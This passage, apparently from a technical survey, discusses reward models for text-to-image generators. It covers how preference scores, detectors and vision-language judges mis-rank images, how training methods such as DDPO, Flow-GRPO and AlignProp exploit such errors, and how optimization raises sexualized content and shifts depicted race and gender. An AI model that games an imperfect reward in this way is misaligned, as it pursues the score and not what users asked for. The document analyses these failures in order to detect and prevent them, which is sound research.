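Suppose the prompt is "six turtles". Image A is a beautiful picture of eight turtles, with b = 1.0 for beauty and m = −0.4 for matching the prompt. Image B is a dull picture of six, with b = −0.2 and m = 0.5. Their totals are 0.6 and 0.3, so A has a 57% chance of winning. Another pair of pictures, equally attractive, could also have totals of 0.6 and 0.3 if the first matched the prompt better, and training would treat the two pairs alike.

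The preference reward has the same problem during training. If voters choose image A, training can fit that vote by increasing the weight on beauty or the weight on matching the prompt. Su and colleagues point out that two images for one prompt often differ in style, flaws and content at the same time, so a model can predict many votes from appearance alone.

Comparing two prompts for the same image avoids this, because b is the same on both sides and cancels. The table below gives the results in percent. The votes are from ImageReward's test set, and the other columns use one image with two descriptions. In the "rearranged" column, both descriptions name the same things in different arrangements.

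| Scorer | Votes | Rearranged | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The three preference rewards from 2023 predict votes better than CLIP but are no better at position or counting. The counting results depend on the test, since on a second set of counting questions every scorer except ImageReward got more than 70% right. The general vision-language model in the last row, which was not trained on votes, scores best in the three visual columns and worst at predicting votes.

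Su and colleagues conclude that training on votes eroded abilities that HPSv3's starting model already had. Part of the gap they found may come from comparing two different models, because they treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the starting model, whereas Ma, Shui and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B. A second experiment avoids this problem and supports the conclusion. Su and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's votes, and its visual accuracy also fell. Models trained with gentler methods that preserved more of this accuracy predicted votes less well.

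Public rankings of generators show a similar mismatch. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared the ranks of eleven commercial generators in a public vote with their scores on checklists of what each prompt requested. Recraft V4 was 29th in the vote but fourth of the eleven on the checklists, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 was 15th in the vote and tenth on the checklists. Some of the difference may come from the checklist prompts, which averaged about 430 words and were chosen to be difficult. Voters glancing at two pictures are also unlikely to check thirty details in each.

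### How the choice of data shapes the score

Ma, Shui and colleagues filtered both their annotators and their image pairs. They first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs. To qualify, an annotator had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set correctly. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% went into training.

These filters remove careless answers, but they also affect what the score measures. The entry test favors people whose taste resembles the artists', and the confidence filter tends to keep pairs with an obvious winner. Annotators may well split between a beautiful image with a missing object and a plainer one that has everything, and the filter would then exclude the pair. It could remove many of the examples that would teach a model how to weigh beauty against fidelity. Ma, Shui and colleagues don't describe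 the discarded pairs, so this remains a guess.

The instructions reinforce this by telling annotators to make an overall judgment that includes detail and artistry, and not to consider only how well the image matches the text. Annotators averaged about ten seconds on one sample pair in the supplement and about six on another, which is enough time to form an impression of two pictures but probably not to check them against a long prompt. The votes also reflect preferences about people and styles, which can bias what a generator produces by default.

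The strict filters apply directly to only about 652,000 of the 1.5 million training pairs. A model trained on hand-picked examples selected another 250,000 from HPSv2's data. The rest came from the PickScore and ImageReward datasets and from choices by Midjourney users. Ma, Shui and colleagues also had HPSv3 estimate the uncertainty of each score, to reduce the influence of doubtful labels. Accuracy on their own test set was 76.3% with an ordinary loss and 76.9% with the uncertainty estimate.

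Ban and colleagues addressed a different shortcut when they built their reward from arena votes. During training, they randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, so that the score would depend less on these properties.

The age of the images also matters. HPSv2's data stop at Stable Diffusion 2.0, and its accuracy falls from 83.3% on its own test set to 65.3% on HPSv3's, which has newer images. Between the same two sets, PickScore's accuracy falls from 79.8% to 65.6%, while HPSv3's falls less, from 85.4% to 76.9%. On MMRB2, a separate benchmark of 1,000 pairs judged by experts, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports 60.2% for HPSv3 and 58.6% for PickScore, so HPSv3's lead over PickScore shrinks from 11.3 points on its own test set to 1.6 points.

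A reward that predicts votes better isn't necessarily a safe training target. *DiT-Reward* (2026) introduces a reward that learned from the same data as HPSv3 and predicts votes better than it on four sets. But generators trained on either reward eventually produced rigid faces and invented details, and followed their prompts less closely.

Adding data other than votes can improve a reward. Su and colleagues trained one on about 120,000 ImageReward pairs and about 37,000 pairs that each had one image and two descriptions, one right and one wrong. The reward predicted votes about as well as HPSv3 and was much more accurate on position, counts and arrangement than other rewards trained on votes. When they used it to pick the best of 50 FLUX.1-Schnell images for each GenEval prompt, 78.1% of the picks were correct, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward. GenEval's object detector played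 no part in the selection.

### Detectors, text readers and judges

An object detector takes an image and, in versions such as Grounding DINO, the names of the things to find. It returns boxes around possible matches, each with a confidence level. Detectors learn from pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. The developer writes a rule that turns the boxes into a reward, such as the counting formula that Liu and colleagues used. The reward reflects only what the rule tests, so an image with the right number of turtles earns the full reward even if they are ugly or in the wrong style.

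An optical character recognition program returns the letters in an image. Developers typically train one on photographs containing text or on images with artificially added words. If the program is used for a reward, the reward depends on how strictly a rule compares its output with the requested words. When Materzyńska and colleagues looked for traces of a target word, they accepted any sufficiently large word that shared at least two letters with it. This rule was sensible for their purpose, but as a reward it would accept "sixx" for "six".

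A text reader also can't determine whether writing belongs in the picture. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a reward that handles this with a vision-language model and a label for each prompt. If the label marks text as optional, the reward penalizes only wrong, malformed or illegible text. If the label marks text as incompatible with the prompt, the reward penalizes any visible writing. Had "six turtles" been labeled incompatible with text, the lettering from the DDPO experiment would have lowered the score.

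A VLM judge is a vision-language model that answers questions about an image or compares two images. It was trained on a broad mixture of images and text, so it can handle requests that no one has built a specialized detector for. Its answers can be turned into a score in several ways. Su and colleagues asked "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and used the probability that the model would answer "Yes" as the score. Another method is to use a checklist of many narrow questions and count the correct items.

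*Arena-T2I Hard* compared judges' answers with one person's on 1,810 checklist questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash matched the person's answers on 93.0% of the questions, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. With about 18 questions per image, that leaves one or two disagreements for a typical image. Random mistakes would mostly average out over a long training run, but if a judge always makes the same mistake about one kind of image, the generator can learn to produce that kind. A checklist also misses anything its questions don't cover.

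General judges are better than older preference rewards at predicting expert choices. In the MMRB2 results from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 75.1% of the choices and GPT-5 matched 70.5%. Their advantage may be smaller when a judge must score each image separately, as the training loops described earlier require. *VIEScore2* (2026) tested such scores on the same benchmark and found 61.4% for GPT-5.6-terra, a newer model, and 57.4% for PickScore. The judges and methods differ between the two papers, so a developer should test a judge in the exact form training will use.

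### Malformed pictures

Hong and colleagues also ran their 202 pairs of sound and malformed images through other kinds of scorer. The table shows the number of pairs in which each scorer rated the sound image higher, rated both the same, or rated the malformed image higher. The accuracy column counts a tie as half correct.

| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
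|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

ORM and UnifiedReward are both fine-tuned vision-language models. ORM assesses whether an image matches its prompt, while UnifiedReward scores images more generally. DeQA measures image quality. With about 200 pairs, chance alone moves a result by several points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor seems to have done somewhat worse than guessing.

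The accuracy column does not separate ties from errors, which affect training differently. A tie, the detector's usual result, favors neither image, while an error rewards the defect. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave both images 1.0, but HPSv2 scored the malformed image higher (0.2988) than the well-formed one (0.2795).

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as *Flow-GRPO* does, can enlarge even a gap this small. If a group contained only these two images, the malformed one would get an advantage of +1 and the sound one −1, however close their scores were. Small scoring errors therefore matter most when the images in a group would otherwise score nearly the same.

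DeQA's result is surprising, because it was the measure that revealed the drop in quality when Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. It may be better at detecting general degradation than at detecting a misshapen object in an otherwise clean picture. Hong and colleagues responded to these failures by building an additional reward targeting such defects. Their table doesn't include HPSv3 or the strongest general judges, so it can't show whether those have the same weakness.

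### When richer pictures score lower

Scores that measure how well an image matches its prompt can also fall when the image gains detail. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a scoring paradox in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They had a language model expand simple prompts, then compared images generated from the simple and expanded versions. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the more detailed images' average CLIP score was lower, falling from 0.340 to 0.326. A BLIP matching score also fell, from 0.831 to 0.757, while the aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

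The effect was much weaker for preference rewards. ImageReward's average fell from 0.955 to 0.914, and HPSv2 and PickScore barely changed. The paradox therefore mainly affects scores that measure similarity to text, although Ba and colleagues apply it to preference rewards too.

They explain it with an approximation:

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in text × information in image)

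Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and a plain image contains 9, including all 4 from the text. The score is 4/√(4 × 9), or about 0.67. If the image gains 7 units of scenery and texture that the text doesn't mention, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5. CLIP doesn't compute these quantities, so the formula is an analogy for how it behaves. Reasoning from the angles leads to the same conclusion, because adding something unrelated to the prompt turns the image's encoding away from the text's.

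Whether the lower score is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. Ba and colleagues automatically rank images from expanded prompts as the best, without asking people to vote on them. Their score avoids the penalty by giving these images full marks. In a separate study with ten annotators, a generator trained on that score won 56.2% of comparisons with the original, and one trained on a companion score that ignores the prompt won 70.9%. People evidently liked some of the added richness. But a reward that never penalizes extra content won't discourage the generator from adding it when the user wants a minimalist picture.

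### Testing a reward before training on it

The pair tests above suggest a procedure that takes little time compared with a training run.

1. Collect prompts from the intended users and generate images with the model that will be trained. A reward that works on pictures from 2023 may not work on these.
2. Make pairs that isolate one difference. Use one image with a right and a wrong description to test counting, position and color. For other faults, pair a sound image with a malformed one, and a wrong image with the same image plus the requested words written on it. Include plain pictures that follow the prompt alongside beautiful ones that don't, and pictures with and without an unrequested addition.
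3. Ask several people which item in each pair better meets the request, without showing them the scores. Keep the pairs they disagree about as a separate group, since these may be the cases where beauty and fidelity conflict.
4. Score everything in the same format that training will use. For each kind of pair, count correct answers, ties and errors separately. Around 200 pairs of each kind give a margin of about seven percentage points either way.
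5. Treat frequent ties as a sign that the reward needs a second measure for that property. Frequent errors are more serious, because training will encourage the fault, so fix or replace the reward before using it.
6. Repeat the test with new images during training. The generator will start producing pictures unlike those in the original pairs, and a reward that ranked the first set correctly may fail on the later ones.

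## How optimizing a reward produces unintended images

Testing a reward on sample pairs shows how it ranks pictures the generator already makes. Training then changes which pictures the generator makes. A reward that overrates one picture in a thousand can look reliable in a test of 200 pairs, and it may be good enough for ranking a handful of finished images. But an algorithm that makes high-scoring pictures more common will also make the overrated ones more common, because it uses only the score. The damage depends on how much the error raises the score and on whether the optimization method can reach the overrated pictures.

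### Policy gradients over denoising steps

DDPO, the algorithm behind the "sixx ttutttas" drawing, is a policy gradient method. It treats each denoising step as a decision, but only the finished image gets a score. Black and colleagues describe how the program turns that score into a change in the generator:

1. For each denoising step, the program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the probability of the step that the generator happened to take.
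2. The program multiplies these effects by the image's score, adjusted for what is typical of the prompt, and changes the weights accordingly.

Without the adjustment, the formula for the change in expected reward J is

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

where θ stands for the weights, c for the prompt, x_t for the picture at step t and x₀ for the finished image. The program can calculate these probabilities exactly because the noise in each step follows a bell curve centered on the network's prediction.

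The formula uses only the reward's output, so the reward can be any program, including one that measures file size. When Black and colleagues rewarded small files, the generator left out the backgrounds and smoothed the animals.

The method gives the same credit to all fifty denoising steps and to everything in the picture. If a high-scoring picture of turtles includes stray lettering, the update reinforces both the turtles and the lettering. Accidental features should average out over many images, but the updates will keep reinforcing any feature that raises the score.

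### Comparisons within a group

Flow-GRPO is also a policy gradient method, but it scores each image relative to others made from the same prompt. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that the reward therefore affects training only through these comparisons. If every image in a group shows a hand with six fingers and loses the same number of points for it, the penalty cancels out and training does nothing to correct the hand.

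A rare high score, on the other hand, has a large effect. Suppose 23 images in a group of 24 score 1 and one overrated image scores 3. By the formula given earlier, the overrated image has an advantage of about +4.8, and each of the others about −0.2. The method limits how much one update can change the probability of a step, but it can reinforce such images each time they appear.

The published formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but according to *CANDOR*, Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A tiny scoring error in one group stays small if scores vary widely elsewhere in the batch, so the magnification described in the previous section is less of a danger with that code.

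The method needs varied images to compare. When Liu and colleagues added very little randomness to the denoising steps, the reward rose slowly, but too much randomness made the images so poor that they earned no reward. They also made training more than four times faster by using 10 denoising steps per image instead of 40. The reward model therefore scores rougher images during training than users receive.

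### Backpropagation through the reward

Many learned rewards are neural networks, so a program can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Backpropagation methods use this information directly:

1. The generator makes an image.
2. The reward model scores it, and the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the score.
3. The program traces these effects back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights.
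4. It changes the weights in the direction that raises the score.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, applies this to a single step partway through denoising and scores an estimate of the finished picture. DRaFT, the method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), runs every denoising step and scores the finished picture itself. Some versions of DRaFT save memory by backpropagating through only the last few steps.

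Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, traced the reward's effects back through more steps with a method called AlignProp. When they traced them through all the steps at every update, the generator collapsed within two training epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. They avoided this by choosing a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, for each update.

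On the same four processors, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 on HPSv2 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. But AlignProp requires a differentiable reward, meaning that the program can trace how small changes in the image change the score. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes that this excludes rule-based rewards such as GenEval's object checks. A detector's confidence level can still work, and Prabhudesai and colleagues used one to train a generator to leave books out of its pictures.

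### Imitating good images and avoiding bad ones

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) introduces a method that needs neither the probabilities of individual denoising steps nor a differentiable reward. The method follows the standard training procedure for flow models, but uses the generator's own pictures instead of real ones. Each picture has a reward r between 0 and 1.

*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) restates the method's equations. Let v_old be the velocity predicted by the generator that made the pictures, v_θ the velocity predicted by the network in training, and b a constant that the developer chooses. The method defines two blends:

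v⁺ = (1 − b)·v_old + b·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b)·v_old − b·v_θ

For each noisy picture, training then reduces

r·|v⁺ − v|² + (1 − r)·|v⁻ − v|²

where v is the correct velocity. If r is 1, only the v⁺ term counts, and the network learns to reproduce the picture. If r is 0, only the v⁻ term counts. Because v⁻ moves in the opposite direction from v_θ, fitting it to the picture pushes the network away from making similar ones.

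*DiffusionNFT* reports that its method is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. The method depends just as much on the reward, since a picture that the reward overrates has a high r and becomes an example to imitate.

### Searching at generation time

Developers can also use a reward without changing the generator. In best-of-N selection, a program generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that this improves the output but requires more computation for each request.

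Noise optimization searches more deliberately. The generator stays fixed while the program adjusts the random noise that the image starts from. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe a version called ReNO, for generators that draw an image in one step:

ε* = argmax_ε R(G(ε, c), c)

Here G is the generator, ε is the starting noise and R is the reward. ReNO follows the reward's gradient to noise that gives a higher reward, and penalizes noise that no longer resembles an ordinary random sample. The multi-step equivalent, DOODL, is very slow. Jena and colleagues estimate it would take about 775 hours of processor time to generate images for a benchmark of about 1,600 prompts.

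*Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that searching for better noise is limited by what the pretrained model can do. This also limits how readily the search finds images that the reward scores too highly, but it can still find some, because the pretrained model produces them too.

### How a rare exploit takes over

A short calculation shows how a rare mistake in the reward can come to dominate the output. Suppose a developer uses a KL penalty of strength β to keep the trained generator near the base model. For one prompt, training then tries to maximize

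E_p[r(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_base)

where p is the new distribution of images and p_base is the base model's. The best possible solution is

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an image is therefore proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β). To see why this is the best solution, substitute p* into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when p equals p*.

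As an illustration, suppose 99.9% of the base model's images are faithful to the prompt and receive a reward of 1. The other 0.1% are exploits, meaning bad images that the reward overrates, and receive a reward of 3.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of exploits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 2.91 |

At β = 0.5, the average reward is up by a tenth, and someone who looked at ten images would have only about a 41% chance of seeing an exploit. Exploits make up half the output at a β of about 0.29 and almost all of it at β = 0.2, so the change happens over a narrow range.

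Making exploits rarer in the base model helps less than reducing the reward gap. If one base-model image in a million were an exploit, rather than one in a thousand, exploits would still make up half the output at a β of about 0.14. This thousandfold reduction only halves the β at which exploits reach that share. If the base share stayed at one in a thousand but exploits scored 2 instead of 3, they would make up about 13% of the output at β = 0.2.

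The share of exploits in the output also depends on how many good pictures score equally high. Suppose 10% of the base model's images were faithful and also scored 3. Exploits would then stay at about 1% of the output however small β became, because the good pictures would grow at the same rate from a base share 100 times as large. An exploit is most dangerous when the generator rarely gets a high score in the intended way. This may have been true in the turtle experiment, if Stable Diffusion 1.4 seldom drew six turtles.

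The formula also helps explain why training can seem to fail suddenly. Suppose each round uses β = 1 but penalizes distance from the previous round's generator instead of from the base model. After n rounds, the result is the same as a single optimization with β = 1/n. In the example, exploits would make up 0.7% of the output after one round, 5% after two, 29% after three, 75% after four and 96% after five.

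Real training only approximates the formula. A network can't adjust the probability of every image separately, and a run may end long before it reaches the optimum. A large β strengthens the KL penalty. *GARDO* (2025) notes that such penalties can prevent the worst hacking but often slow learning and hinder exploration.

### The same exploit in best-of-N

With the same illustrative numbers, the chance that at least one of N candidates is an exploit is

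1 − 0.999^N

An exploit scores 3 and every other image scores 1, so the program picks an exploit whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of N images is an exploit is 1.6% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 1,000. A program that chooses among a few candidates would therefore rarely return a bad picture, while one that searches through a thousand usually would.

The formula also gives the chance that a policy gradient method encounters the exploit in the first place. That chance is 2.4% for a group of 24 images, but 68% for the 1,152 images that Ban and colleagues scored in each round when they trained FLUX.2. Once training reinforces an exploit, its share rises in the next round, so later batches are more likely to contain it, whereas best-of-N selection leaves its share unchanged.

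Training can also lead a model to make images that the base model almost never would. The incompressibility run reached pure noise gradually, through changes that each raised the file size. The rarity of an exploit in the base model's output is therefore weak protection if a series of small improvements leads to it.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Jena and colleagues prove a result that they call the inevitability of reward hacking. They consider an optimizer that can choose any probability distribution over images, with no penalty for leaving the base model and no aim except to maximize the expected reward. For each prompt, the best distribution gives all its probability to the highest-scoring image:

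p*(x | c) = δ(x − x*), where x* = argmax_x r(x, c)

The symbol δ means that the generator always produces x*. This maximizes the average score because an average can't exceed the highest value, and moving probability from any lower-scoring image to x* raises the average. As β approaches zero, the tilting formula gives the same answer.

The proof assumes that only one image earns the maximum reward. If several tie, any mixture of them is optimal. Rule-based rewards often violate this assumption because they give the top score to a huge number of different pictures. For example, a reward that only checks for six turtles scores every picture with six turtles equally, so the theorem doesn't imply that the generator will settle on one.

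Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean a loss of variety, which is narrower in one way than the definition used so far and broader in another. Their proof applies even to a reward that measured intent perfectly, in which case the generator would end up drawing one excellent picture of six turtles over and over. The theorem doesn't show that the picture would have the wrong number of turtles or an undeserved score, because whether x* is a good picture depends on the reward.

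This largely resolves a disagreement with the DRaFT paper, which attributed reward hacking to deficiencies in existing rewards. Loss of variety can come from the objective itself, while a bad picture can get the highest score only if the reward overrates it. The DRaFT experiments also switched off random parts of the reward network during training, in some cases more than 95% of it, but a collapse still occurred. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over these random choices produces another fixed reward, with its own highest-scoring image. Adding two rewards together has the same result.

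The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly variety disappears or how much a real network would lose. Experiments suggest that the loss can be severe. After Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore by backpropagation, its pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn had nearly the same pose and background. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore using Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, it settled into one style and drew nearly identical images from different starting noise. Its DeQA image-quality score was 4.16, slightly above the base model's 4.07, so checking image quality alone would have missed the problem.

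### Training runs on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to see what different rewards do over a whole training run. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones. These experiments therefore also show that the problem isn't limited to diffusion and flow models.

They trained separate copies on HPS, on the detector Grounding DINO, on the prompt-matching model ORM, and on HPS and Grounding DINO together. They planned each run for three passes through the training prompts, or about 3,000 steps. During training, they tracked eight automatic scores of preference, image quality and match to the prompt.

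Each reward used alone mainly improved scores of its own kind. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the scores for objects and prompt matching fell. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score for whichever reward was used, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward produced steadier and more moderate gains.

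The HPS run's scores also began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so the published curves stop there. In reward hacking, the training reward usually stays high, unlike in this collapse, which Hong and colleagues don't explain. The earlier part of the run is stronger evidence of hacking, because HPS was still rising while the prompt-matching scores were falling.

The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Optimizing HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated color, which remained when Hong and colleagues added the detector. *NormGuard* (2026) likewise lists color bias, over-sharpening and unnatural lighting among the effects of optimizing HPS or PickScore. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. Scenery doesn't raise a detector's score, and a plain background probably makes objects easier to detect.

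Malformed structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, appeared under every reward. The paired-image test in the previous section showed that none of the rewards reliably penalized such defects. It is less clear whether training caused them. Hong and colleagues found that a separate score for freedom from defects didn't meaningfully improve during training, which could simply mean that the base model's defects persisted.

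Comparing against the base model helps distinguish the two possibilities. The table shows scores from WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o graded how well images matched their prompts (consistency) and how realistic they looked. Higher scores are better.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
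| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

At the smaller size, every reward improved both grades, despite the visible defects. At the larger size, training on HPS lowered both grades while raising a separate aesthetics grade from 0.553 to 0.653, the clearest case of reward hacking in the study. The larger base model was better to begin with, which may be why HPS harmed it after helping the smaller one. ORM and the combined reward improved both grades at both sizes, so training on an imperfect reward doesn't always make a generator worse.

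The falling scores in the other runs are harder to interpret. Neither DeQA nor the aesthetic predictor did well on the paired-image test, so a drop in either is weak evidence that the pictures became more malformed. A bare scene may also suit some users.

### Are gradient-based methods easier to hack?

Several papers suggest that backpropagating through a reward leads to more reward hacking than policy gradients do. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that ReFL quickly raised the ImageReward score while filling images with excessive detail and high-frequency noise. Hong and colleagues call that paper's broader claim about gradient-based methods a hypothesis. *Advantage Weighted Matching* lists a higher risk of hacking among the drawbacks of these methods.

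A plausible reason is that backpropagation computes exactly which pixel changes would raise the score, including fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. A policy gradient method has to produce such a pattern by chance and then detect its effect among all the other differences between images. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It links reward hacking to rewards whose scores change sharply with small changes in the image, and finds that using gradients from a smoothed version of the reward reduces the hacking.

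The speed of AlignProp's collapse also fits the claim, but people preferred its pictures to DDPO's when Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models with both methods on HPSv2. AlignProp won 82.4% of comparisons on image quality and 63.6% on agreement with the text, with 500 responses to each question. It had also optimized the proxy harder, raising the reward on the training prompts from the base model's 2.74 to 3.30, while DDPO reached only 2.87.

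That comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the two generators had very different rewards and DDPO had barely moved from the base model. AlignProp also benefited from random truncation. For the aesthetic reward, which doesn't depend on the prompt, Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped training at the seventh epoch to keep the images from losing their connection to the text.

Policy gradients also produce many failures. DDPO produced both the false lettering and the high-frequency noise described earlier, and Flow-GRPO badly damaged image quality when Liu and colleagues used it to train a model on GenEval without a KL penalty. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows a generator adding unrequested people to images late in training with Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant of Flow-GRPO.

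A fairer test compares images from two methods at the same reward, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does for Flow-GRPO and its own method. At matched rewards, Flow-GRPO's images had drifted further in style, which the paper attributes to noisier updates. Flow-GRPO also eventually produced grid-like artifacts that came and went during training, while the new method never did. The result doesn't rank the two families, because the paper's authors judged the images themselves and their method doesn't backpropagate through the reward. It does count against the idea that noisy updates protect a generator from reward hacking.

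The evidence suggests that backpropagation can reach a reward's weak points sooner, but it doesn't establish that the images are worse at a given reward. The difference in speed is reason enough for a developer who switches methods to change how often they inspect the output. Checking every two hours would allow about eleven inspections during the 23-hour DDPO run, but none during the 48 minutes AlignProp needed to reach the same score. Scheduling checks by how much the reward has risen would avoid this problem.

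## Checking for content and styles nobody requested

Someone inspecting images during training has to look beyond the items in the prompt. Suppose a user requests a full-body photo of a woman holding a book, and the image shows her with the book but wearing far less than the scene implies. The image could still pass every question on a faithfulness checklist. The exposed skin is unrequested content, meaning anything salient that the prompt neither asked for nor implied. Style and mood can go wrong in the same way, as when a prompt describes a grim scene and the generator draws it in cheerful colors.

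A single image rarely proves much, because a model asked for a doctor has to give the doctor a particular appearance even if the prompt doesn't describe one. A developer can see the problem by comparing many images made before and after optimization.

### Sexualized images

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, made such a comparison with ReNO, which searches for starting noise that gives a higher reward. They applied it to the one-step generators SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. ReNO leaves the generator unchanged, so any difference between the first and last images comes from the search.

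They ran the search with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor. As a neutral baseline, they added a reward that depends only on how much fine detail an image has, much like the file-size reward in the DDPO experiments. The paper's main text describes this reward as increasing fine detail, but the formula in the supplement decreases it. Neither version uses votes or pictures of people.

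The prompts for this test named a gender and often a race and an activity, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier sorted each image into one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and the researchers counted every image above the lowest level, "neutral". They also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, leaving out the face.

PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over the three generators. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The published examples include undressing, sexualized poses and nudity, but the flagged images also include milder ones, so the 19 points don't measure nudity alone.

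The votes used to train PickScore are a plausible cause. They come from Pick-a-Pic, a collection built from anonymous users' own prompts. Earlier research led by Abdel Magid found child sexual abuse material in it, so some users were evidently making sexual images, and training on their votes may have led PickScore to give more explicit pictures higher scores. The ReNO experiments don't test this explanation.

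### Changes in race and gender

A second set of prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". One-step generators tend to draw similar people for such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the neutral prompt. The search often failed, and 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images ended up in the "White" category.

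They then optimized each image and compared its category before and after. A program assigned the categories by comparing each image's CLIP encoding with average encodings of photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. The table gives the percentage of images that changed category in two of the comparisons.

| Reward | From Black to White | From female to male |
|---|---|---|
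| Neutral baseline | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| PickScore | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 32.8 | 25.8 |
| ImageReward | 80.5 | 38.6 |
| HPS | 86.1 | 16.2 |

Some images change category under any optimization, and the baseline shows roughly how many. The baseline matters even more for other groups, such as images that began as Latino. A third of these became White under the neutral reward, so PickScore's 24.4% is not evidence of a push toward White faces. Under HPS, 88.5% became White, far above the baseline.

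The researchers also ran the search in reverse, to lower the score. With HPS, 16.2% of images went from White to Black, compared with 0.2% when the search raised the score, and the shift from Black to White fell to 23.6%. If the generators had only been returning to their default, reversing the search shouldn't have made this much difference.

### Tracing the shift to the scores

The second half of the study leaves out the generators and tests the rewards on existing images. It uses three collections of matched pictures, in which the same face or scene appears with people of different races and genders. For each reward and prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fit the equation

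score ≈ β₀ + β₁·race + β₂·gender + β₃·(race × gender)

after rescaling the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient β₂ is the average difference between pictures of women and pictures of men, and β₃ captures any extra difference for particular combinations of race and gender. If a reward measured only image quality, and the matched pictures were equally good, all the coefficients except β₀ would be close to zero.

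For a typical reward, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences in score named an occupation. Pictures of women tended to score higher for jobs that mostly women hold in the United States, and pictures of men for jobs that mostly men hold. The only exceptions were some majority-female occupations where pictures of men scored higher. Gender affected scores less when pictures showed uniforms and realistic workplaces, which are other evidence of the person's job.

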